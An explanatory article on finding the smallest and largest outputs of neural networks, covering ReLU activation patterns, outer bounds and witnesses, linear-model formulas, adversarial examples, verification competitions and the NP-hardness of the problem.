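# Finding the smallest and largest outputs of a neural network over a set of inputs

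## What does it mean to find a network's smallest and largest output?

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the data, and the numbers then stay fixed. Finding the network's smallest and largest output means finding how low and how high the output can go when the input varies within stated limits. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, give the example of a network that steers a car by camera, and ask how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if each pixel may be off by up to 5%. Researchers call the task output range analysis, range verification or output optimisation. It belongs to neural network verification, the field concerned with proving what trained networks can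 and cannot output.

An early version of the problem came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) consider a network that estimates the future reward for each action. To choose the best action, the program has to find the input with the highest output at every time step. Later work is mostly about safety. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) wanted limits on the commands that a network can send to a machine, because an out-of-range command might lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit.

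### The network as a function

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with nearly the smallest possible network, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). It multiplies a number x by the weight 2, adds the bias 1, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise.

Larger networks repeat this in layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

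z_i = σ(W_i · z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_{i−1} is the list of numbers coming from the layer before, W_i is a table of weights, b_i is a list of biases, and σ applies a function such as the ReLU to each entry. The first list is the input and the last is the output. With ReLUs, the whole computation consists of multiplying, adding and comparing with zero.

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is small enough to check by hand and already shows most of the difficulties:

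f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(−2·x1 − 1), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

This is the example network. Here are its values at three points.

| Input (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(−2·x1 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for that input. At (1, 0.5) the pattern is on, on, off, and for every input with that pattern the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. At (−1, 0) the pattern is off, off, on, and the formula becomes −2·x1 − 1. A ReLU network is linear when the pattern is fixed, so it is made up of linear pieces, which meet without jumps. If a single piece filled the whole box, a short formula would give both extremes, so the difficulty comes from having many pieces.

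### Input set, objective and output range

The input set contains every input that meets a condition chosen in advance, without reference to the output. The set is usually a box, which gives each coordinate of the input a lower and an upper limit, as in the example network. Liu and colleagues also describe polytopes and balls. A polytope is a region defined by linear inequalities, such as the box above with the extra condition x1 + x2 ≤ 1. A ball contains every input within some distance of a chosen one, such as all small alterations of a particular photograph. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the ball is itself a box.

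The objective is the number whose smallest and largest values we want. For a network with one output, it is that output. For a network with several, Strong and colleagues allow any weighted sum of them, which is useful because outputs tend to move together. Suppose a classifier has two scores, x + 1 for "cat" and x for "dog", with x between 0 and 2, and picks the higher. The cat score ranges over [1, 3] and the dog score over [0, 2]. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show by themselves whether "dog" can ever win. But the cat score minus the dog score, a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, is always 1, so "dog" never wins. Dutta and colleagues propose testing a classifier by the separate ranges of its scores. They state the test as an equivalence, though only one direction holds. Ranges that exclude a label show that no input produces it, but ranges that permit a label don't show that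 some input does.

The output range is the interval from the network's smallest output to its largest output over the input set. For the example network, it is [0, 2].

The network reaches both ends of its output range if the input set is bounded and includes its edges. Dutta and colleagues derive this from the fact that the network is a continuous function. The edges matter because if x1 in the example network had to stay strictly below 1, the output could get arbitrarily close to 2 without reaching it.

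### Why reaching a value is easier than ruling one out

One input is enough to show that the example network can output 2. Anyone can compute the output for (1, 0.5) and check that it is 2. An input whose computed output shows that the network reaches a value is called a witness.

Showing that no allowed input gives more than 2 requires an argument that covers the whole box at once, because the box contains infinitely many points and we can't check them one by one. The minimum is simple to prove, and the maximum takes more work. A sum of ReLUs cannot be negative, and (0, 0) gives 0, so the minimum is exactly 0.

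The inner estimate is the interval from the smallest to the largest output of the witnesses found so far, and it always lies within the output range. After the first two rows of the table above, it is [0, 1], and the third row widens it to [0, 2]. An outer bound is an interval proved to contain the output range, though it may be wider than the range. The interval [0, 5] is an outer bound for the example network.

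The gap is the distance between the best witness and the outer bound on the same side. In the example, it is 5 − 2 = 3 at the upper end and zero at the lower end. A zero gap means that the extreme is known exactly. A positive gap does not show which of the two can be improved. In the example, no input gives more than 2, so only the bound can be improved, but someone who knew only the numbers 2 and 5 might reasonably search for an input that gives 4.

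*BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes a tool that uses an inner estimate of a network's output range as if it were an outer bound. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the box, estimates the smallest and largest output from the results, and reports that a safety property holds if those estimates are compatible with it. On a smooth network with few inputs this will often give the right answer. But Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, built networks on which it would fail badly. Each has 12 inputs between −1 and 1 and at least six hidden layers of 64 units, and its largest output is on a narrow spike that random inputs miss. In one of them the maximum is about 11.375, but the output never exceeds 5.93 outside the region around the spike. A sampler that missed this region would report a maximum of at most 5.93 however many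 points it drew, and its samples would not reveal the error.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave these networks to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which found the maximum in all 20 cases. For the network just mentioned, the model's answer included an input that produces the maximum value and a certificate, in exact fractions, that no input in the box produces a larger one. Both are needed to show that a value is exactly the largest or smallest output.

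When the exact range is unknown, we can still estimate how loose a bound is. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) divides the width of the proved interval by the width of the interval that sampled outputs span. The sampled interval can't be wider than the exact range, so this ratio can only overstate the looseness. For the example network, the outer bound [0, 5] has width 5 and the outputs in the first two rows of the table span an interval of width 1, which gives a ratio of 5 / 1 = 5. The exact range has width 2, so the true ratio is 5 / 2 = 2.5.

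### How close is close enough?

An outer bound is easy to get, since "minus infinity to plus infinity" is always a correct answer, as Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*. Narrower bounds can be nearly as useless. Strong and colleagues remark that knowing that a car's most extreme steering angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees probably guarantees little about how it will drive.

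Dutta and colleagues therefore put a tolerance into the definition of the problem. The range estimation problem takes a network F, an input set P that linear inequalities describe, and a tolerance δ > 0. A solution is an interval [ℓ, u] with two properties:

- F(x) lies in [ℓ, u] for every x in P;
- the maximum of F over P is at least u − δ, and the minimum is at most ℓ + δ.

The first condition makes the interval an outer bound, and the second keeps each end within δ of the true smallest or largest output. For the example network with δ = 0.1, the interval [−0.05, 2.08] satisfies both. The interval [0, 2.3] contains every output but is too wide, and [0, 1.95] fails the first condition because it leaves out an output.

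### Threshold questions

Many users only want to know whether any input in the input set gives an output above (or below) a given limit. This is called a threshold question. A verifier is a program that answers threshold questions with a proof or a witness.

Even a rough range answers many threshold questions at once. In the example network, the best witness is 1 and the outer bound is 5. The witness shows that the output can exceed 0.5, and the outer bound shows that it cannot exceed 6. Neither settles whether the output can exceed 3, although the true answer is no. Similarly, if the output is required to stay within an interval [a, b], the network meets the requirement when both outer bounds lie inside [a, b] and violates it when a witness lies outside. If neither is the case, the question remains open.

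A verifier is sound if it never reports a false bound or property, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

The rules of the field's annual competition distinguish a witness from a proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that each task describes a violation, and a tool must either find an input that fits the description or prove that none exists. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that claims a violation. The organisers check its input by running it through the network, which is quicker than checking a claim that no such input exists.

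To prove such a claim, verifiers commonly use a relaxation, a simpler problem that allows everything the true one allows and more, so its maximum is at least the true maximum. Over the box, the three ReLUs of the example network can reach 2, 2 and 1, and the relaxation lets them reach these values all at once, which gives the outer bound of 5. No real input produces all three values, because the first requires x1 = 1 and the third requires x1 = −1. When a relaxation is too loose, branch and bound can tighten it by splitting the problem into parts, bounding each part separately, and discarding the parts that cannot beat the best witness.

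A verifier that only answers yes or no can still find a network's smallest or largest output, by bisection. Suppose the maximum lies between 0 and 8. The first question is whether any output exceeds 4. If the answer is yes, the maximum lies in the upper half of the interval, and if no, in the lower half. Each later question halves the remaining interval in the same way. Finding the maximum to within 0.01 takes ten questions, which reduce the interval's width to about 0.0078.

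Strong and colleagues used this method as a baseline and ran it until the remaining interval was narrower than 0.0001, which would take 17 questions from a width of 8. A "yes" that comes with a witness can shorten the search. On the example network, the answer is no at thresholds 4 and 2 and yes at threshold 1. If the verifier happens to return (1, 0.5) as its witness, the known lower limit rises to 2, which is already the upper limit, and the search ends after three questions. The number of questions is rarely a problem, but each one may take a lot of computation, and successive questions repeat much of the same work. Bisection also needs a verifier that settles every question, since an "unknown" gives no reason to discard either half.

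### The smallest change that produces a given output

People often confuse finding an extreme output with a related problem. Strong and colleagues compare the two. The first is to find the most extreme output over a fixed set of inputs, as in the steering example. The second is to find the smallest change to a given input that produces a chosen output, such as the smallest change to a picture of a person that makes the network classify it as a stop sign. Liu and colleagues call the answer to the second problem the maximum allowable disturbance, because it measures how much the input can change before the output stops being correct.

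The answer to the first problem is in units of output, and the answer to the second is in units of input. In the example network, suppose the inputs start at (0, 0) and we measure a change by the larger of the changes in x1 and x2. If neither input may move by more than 0.5, the largest output is 1, which answers the first problem. To get an output of 1.5, one of the inputs has to move by at least 0.75, which answers the second. The two problems are linked because a box around (0, 0) that allows changes of up to r has a largest output of 2r, so the smallest change that reaches a target output is the r at which 2r equals the target. Nobody has such a formula for larger networks, but a verifier can still find the smallest change by bisecting on the size of the box instead of on the output.

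The second problem depends on the starting input. For one small network that classifies handwritten digits, Strong and colleagues found an image that was misclassified after a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For another image, the specific error they were looking for required a change of at least 0.048 per pixel.

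## What does calculus give when the model is linear?

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so f(x) = w·x + b. Short formulas give both its output range and the smallest input change that reaches a given output. These formulas don't generally apply to a whole ReLU network, because it consists of many linear pieces whose weights and constants can differ.

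The usual way to find a function's extremes is to look for points where the gradient is zero. The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. At a maximum inside the input set, all of these rates must be zero, because otherwise a small step in some direction would raise the output. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector w at every point. Unless every weight is zero, no interior point can be an extreme, so both extremes lie on the edge of the input set, at positions that depend on the set's shape.

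### Boxes

Suppose input i may vary between l_i and u_i. The term w_i·x_i involves no other input, so we can maximise each term separately. An input with a positive weight goes to its upper limit and an input with a negative weight goes to its lower limit:

maximum = b + sum over i of the larger of w_i·l_i and w_i·u_i.

The minimum uses the smaller of the two products. For example, if w = (2, −3, 0.5), b = 1, and each input is between −1 and 1, the maximum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 6.5, at (1, −1, 1). The minimum is 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, at the opposite corner, (−1, 1, −1).

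This calculation gives both an input that attains the maximum and a proof that no allowed input does better, because no allowed input can make any single term larger. It also takes little computation. A box with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, has about 10^236 corners, but the signs of the weights determine which corner gives the maximum, so no search is needed.

### Balls

In a Euclidean ball of radius r around a centre c, the inputs share a budget, since moving one of them leaves less room for the others. Lagrange multipliers handle this case. At the best point on the surface, the gradient of the output must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint ‖x − c‖² = r², because otherwise we could slide along the surface and raise the output. This gives

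w = 2λ(x − c),

so x − c is parallel to w. Its length is r, which leaves two candidates, x = c ± r·w/‖w‖. Substituting them into the model gives the range f(c) ± r‖w‖. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·(x − c) ≤ ‖w‖·‖x − c‖, confirms that no other point in the ball gives more.

A 1-norm ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. The output changes most when the entire allowed change is made to the input whose weight is largest in absolute value.

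All three cases follow one rule. For a way ‖·‖ of measuring changes, the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The output range over a ball of radius r is then f(c) plus or minus r times the dual norm. With the same w and b, a centre at the origin and r = 1, the results are:

| Input set | Dual norm of w | Output range | Input that gives the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
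| Box (each input within 1) | 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5 | [−4.5, 6.5] | (1, −1, 1) |
| Euclidean ball | √(4 + 9 + 0.25) ≈ 3.64 | [−2.64, 4.64] | (0.55, −0.82, 0.14) |
| 1-norm ball | 3 | [−2, 4] | (0, −1, 0) |

The rule also gives the smallest change that reaches a target output t, which is |t − f(c)| divided by the dual norm. Moving every input by 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18 is enough to bring the score in the example from 1 to 0. The smallest change is 0.27 in Euclidean distance and 0.33 in the 1-norm.

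### General linear constraints

Some conditions involve several inputs at once, so the best value for one input depends on the others. Maximising a linear function under linear inequalities is called linear programming. Adding the condition x1 − x2 ≤ 1 to the box above rules out the corner (1, −1, 1), where x1 − x2 = 2. The new maximum is 4.5, at (0, −1, 1).

A linear function on a bounded polytope always has a maximum at a vertex, meaning a corner of the polytope. From any other point, we can move both ways along some line without leaving the polytope, and at least one direction does not lower the output. We follow that direction until we meet another constraint, and repeat until we reach a vertex.

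To prove that no allowed input gives more than 4.5, we multiply three of the constraints by non-negative numbers and add them:

- 2 × (x1 − x2 ≤ 1)
- 1 × (−x2 ≤ 1)
- 0.5 × (x3 ≤ 1)

The sum is 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 0.5·x3 ≤ 3.5, and adding b = 1 gives f(x) ≤ 4.5.

In general, write the constraints as Ax ≤ d. Any list y of non-negative multipliers with Aᵀy = w proves an upper bound on w·x, because w·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·d. Finding the multipliers with the smallest y·d is also a linear program, called the dual. By the strong duality theorem, if the original problem has a finite maximum, the best dual bound equals it. The optimal multipliers therefore prove the maximum, and anyone can check the proof by multiplying and adding. For a box, the nonzero multipliers are the absolute values of the weights.

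### Functions of a linear score

The same method works when the output is an increasing function of a linear score. Logistic regression turns a score z into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since σ increases with z, the inputs that give the extreme scores also give the extreme probabilities. Over the box in the example, the scores range from −4.5 to 6.5, so the probabilities range from about 0.011 to 0.998.

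Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this to a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the sign of its weight to choose the harmful direction. This raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because the formula is exact for this model, no other change of up to 0.25 per pixel moves the score further. The formula also lets one train against the worst case without searching for it. If the label y is 1 or −1 and each pixel may move by up to ε, the margin y(w·x + b) falls by at most ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|), so one can train the model on the margin minus this amount.

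If the function does not always increase or always decrease, its extremes can come from inputs inside the set. For scores z between −4.5 and 6.5, z² ranges from 0 to 42.25, and the minimum comes from inputs with z = 0. Finding these extremes is still a problem in one variable, but a network with several ReLUs combines several scores, and usually no single input is best for all of them.

### Applying the recipe to a network

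Applying the recipe to a network by checking only the corners of the box can give the wrong range. In the example network, the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 2, while (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 1, so this check gives [1, 2]. The actual output range is [0, 2], because the network outputs 0 on the whole triangle with vertices (0, 0), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which contains no corner of the box. Every ReLU has an input of zero or less on that triangle.

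The corner rule gives the correct maximum here because this network adds its ReLUs with positive weights. The function is therefore convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, and a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. If the last layer has negative weights, the maximum may not be at a corner. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) is 0 at both ends and 1 at x = 0, so the corner rule gives [0, 0], but the true range is [0, 1].

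The other way is to take the network's value and gradient at one point, extend them as a straight-line formula (the tangent), and use the box rule on that formula. For the example network, the result depends heavily on the point:

| Tangent at | Formula | Range of the formula over the box |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 2·x1 | [−2, 2] |
| (−0.75, 0) | −2·x1 − 1 | [−3, 1] |
| (−0.25, 0) | 0 | [0, 0] |

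The interval [−2, 2] contains the output range, but the calculation does not guarantee this. The interval [−3, 1] is not an outer bound, because the output sometimes exceeds 1, and it is not an inner estimate either, because the network never outputs −3. The corner rule at least gives only values that the network reaches.

The tangent at (−0.75, 0) is also a poor guide to where the maximum is. It points to x1 = −1, where the network outputs 1. At (−1, 0), no small step within the box raises the output, so a search that only takes uphill steps would stop there. At (−0.25, 0), the gradient is zero, so the tangent gives no direction.

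The lower ends of all three intervals are valid lower bounds because the example network is convex, and a tangent to a convex function never lies above the function. Trained networks are rarely convex, so in general neither end of such an interval is guaranteed to be a valid bound.

### When a tangent is safe

A tangent gives the exact range if no ReLU switches between on and off within the input set, because the network is then linear on the whole set. This happens in the example network when the box around (0.5, 0) is shrunk to a half-width of 0.25. The box rule then gives a range of [0, 1] for both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and [−2.5, −1.5] for −2·x1 − 1. None of the three changes sign, so the output is 2·x1 throughout the box and its range is exactly [0.5, 1.5].

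The same check works for deeper networks, one layer at a time. If no ReLU switches in the first layer, the inputs to the second layer's ReLUs are linear in x, and the box rule gives their exact ranges. The check fails at the first ReLU whose input range includes both positive and negative numbers.

If some ReLUs switch, a tangent can still bound the output when combined with a proven bound on its error. Over the full box, the example network's output minus the tangent 2·x1 lies between 0 and 3. The tangent lies between −2 and 2, so the output lies between −2 and 5. This range contains every output, but it is wider than the [0, 5] found by bounding each ReLU separately.

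The error of 3 came from an argument specific to this small network. A more general bound multiplies the distance from the tangent point by the largest change in the gradient over the input set. For the tangent at (0.5, 0), the farthest corner is 1.80 away, and the largest gradient change is from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), which has length 4. The product is about 7.2, more than twice the true error. For a large network, it is also hard to prove a limit on how much the gradient can change. Verifiers therefore usually replace the tangent with linear functions that provably lie above and below the network's output.

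### The linear account of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the box formula to argue that many input changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. If the model has n inputs, the average absolute weight is m, and every input may move by ε, then the output can change by up to εmn. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output can change by 0.1 for a model with 100 inputs, and by about 150 for one with 150,528 inputs, the size of a standard colour image. They proposed that neural networks behave similarly, since designers choose units such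 as ReLUs partly because nearly linear networks are easy to train.

They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes the gradient of the training cost at an image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For a network, this only applies the box rule to a tangent approximation of the cost, but it worked well as an attack. With ε = 0.25 it made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, and with ε = 0.1 it made another misclassify 87.15% of small colour photographs. The account could also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since models that resemble the same linear classifier should make similar mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

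These results show that the tangent often points in a harmful direction. They are weaker evidence that the network is linear between the original input and the altered one, because an attack succeeds whenever a wrong label gets the highest score, even if the tangent predicted the scores badly.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that although the possible change in a linear score grows with the number of inputs, the score grows too, and the ratio stays the same. They trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. At both sizes, getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white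 in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so changing its answer means visibly turning black into white. In their view, adversarial examples depend on how close the boundary between the classes lies to the data, which linearity alone does not determine.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that an image and its altered version lie on the same linear piece of a trained network. Their method computes every linear piece that a network has along a straight line between two inputs. The line between an image and its altered version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction.

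This alone does not refute the account, since neighbouring pieces could have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines. This counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but it fits the box formula, because a linear function with small weights cannot change much.

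Theorists have had more success with the linear account, but their results are for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that for most such networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before, most inputs have an adversarial example nearby, and that gradient descent with small steps finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step is enough for wide networks with a single hidden layer.

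In the setting Bubeck and colleagues study, the input has d coordinates and length √d, while the output and the gradient both have size about 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient can therefore change the output's sign, and the step's length relative to the input's shrinks like 1/√d. Bubeck and colleagues describe this as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The result is consistent with the measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur, because training can make a network much less linear than it was with random weights.

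The number of inputs does seem to matter in practice. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on high-resolution images shrunk to a series of smaller sizes. Attacks needed less distortion on larger images, which differs from Tanay and Griffin's result for linear classifiers on enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

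Linearity is now one of several explanations for adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism. They suggest superposition as an explanation: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to this interference.

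In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For small colour photographs, which have 3,072 input values, they estimate that this set has about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of the class. A set that fills so much of the space lies close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to attack. This correlation supports the explanation but does not show which causes the other.

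### Checking a network against a linear model

A linear approximation is useful for safety analysis if someone proves how far the network can depart from it. The task in the LinearizeNN benchmark is to prove such a bound for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark comes from *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), whose aim was to analyse a controller that reacts continuously instead of once a second.

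In this system, a network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line (p) and how far its heading is off (θ). The steering command is −0.74p − 0.44θ. If the estimates were perfect, the controller would be exactly linear, and the box rule would give commands between −11.8 and 11.8 for p within 10 metres and θ within 10 degrees. The network's errors make the problem difficult. To keep the input set manageable, the study replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from p, θ and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs.

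ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell they sampled points, fitted a linear model by regression, and took the largest and smallest differences between the network and the model as a margin. A verifier then has to settle whether

A·x + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_ub

holds for every x in the region around the cell, where A and b define the linear model and U_lb and U_ub are the lower and upper margins. This amounts to two threshold questions about the network's output minus the linear model. Verifiers at the time could not handle conditions that combine inputs and outputs, so the study added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output layer.

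The check was necessary because a margin computed from samples can be smaller than the largest error. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, failed to settle about 80% of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours for each. The margins held in most of the cells they settled, but in a few the verifiers found inputs at which the network went about 5% beyond the limit. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened all margins by 10% and repeated the safety analysis. The share of cells from which the aircraft would stay on the runway fell only from 84% to 83%, though for most cells this result still depended on margins that no verifier had proved.

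*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) already included the problem among its benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 instances in the 2026 competition, proving 59 margins and finding a violation of the other. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple settled 15. Sixty instances are far fewer than 16,384 cells, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but α,β-CROWN and nnenum were both among the nine.

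## Why is the problem hard for a network?

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that share an activation pattern, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest outputs on each region. Comparing these outputs across all regions always gives the exact answer, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### One linear program per region

An activation pattern translates into linear inequalities. In the example network, the pattern on, off, on means that x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and −2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0. On the part of the box where these hold, the output is (x1 + x2) + (−2·x1 − 1) = x2 − x1 − 1, which is largest at (−1, 1). Doing the same for every pattern gives the full output range:

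| Pattern | Output | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | 2·x1 | 0 | 2 |
| on, off, off | x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| off, on, off | x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 |
| on, off, on | x2 − x1 − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off, on, on | −x1 − x2 − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off, off, on | −2·x1 − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off, off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only seven of the 2³ = 8 on/off patterns of the three ReLUs occur. All three can't be on at once, because the first two are both on only if x1 is at least 0, and the third is on only if x1 is below −0.5.

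N ReLUs allow at most 2^N patterns, which *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) calls the trivial upper bound. Taking the number of inputs into account gives a tighter bound. With two inputs and one hidden layer (a layer of ReLUs between input and output), each ReLU switches along a straight line, so n ReLUs divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Three ReLUs give at most 7 pieces, and a hundred give at most 5,051, compared with the trivial bound of 2^100, or about 10^30. With d inputs, the number of pieces grows at most like n^d.

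Each further layer can cut every existing linear region again. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of regions grows at most like n^(hd). It also gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program on each.

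*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the largest possible number of linear regions grows exponentially with a network's depth but only polynomially with its width. A bound in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) implies that some network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten ReLUs has at least 6^10 regions, about 60 million. A network with two inputs and all 50 ReLUs in a single hidden layer has at most 1,276.

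Typical networks have far fewer linear regions than the exponential maximum. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), exponential counts require very special weights. For random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs. But a network can have few regions along every line and still have a vast number in total. For example, no line crosses more than 101 regions in a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, but if the network has 100 or more inputs, all 2^100 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs can occur.

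### From a logical formula to a network

A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. A box can have a huge number of corners, but for a linear model you can find the corner with the largest output from the signs of the weights. To argue that networks allow no such shortcut, researchers show that a method that always found a network's maximum quickly could also be used to solve a famous hard problem quickly.

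That problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables or negated variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Nobody knows an algorithm that always does this in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. 3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

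Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translate a formula into a network as follows:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause whose three terms add up to s becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The ReLU ensures that two or three true terms count no more than one.
- The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, it equals m exactly when all of them are true.

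This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a box also allows fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the output is m, even for a formula that no assignment satisfies.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by adding the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x and requiring its value to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small number. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including fractions such as 0.5, where the expression is 0. They replace it with ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), the distance from x to 0.5. For x from 0 to 1, this equals 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired the proof in a later version.

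The SAT ReLU benchmark turns this kind of construction into test problems for verifiers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, describe networks with two outputs, y1 and y2, for which the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input in the box gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. There is one hidden layer, with one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. These formulas fit that description:

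y1 = 1 − sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − s)

y2 = sum over inputs of (0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.5))

Each failed clause lowers y1, and y2 adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. For the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c)", some values are:

| Input (a, b, c) | y1 | y2 | y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
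| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The difference y1 − y2 is itself the output of a network with one hidden layer. Its maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 otherwise, even with fractional inputs. When the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause. If the three inputs in that clause are a total distance T from their rounded values, the clause's terms add up to T, so the clause lowers y1 by at least 1 − T. The distances also raise y2 by at least T, so together they lower the difference by at least 1.

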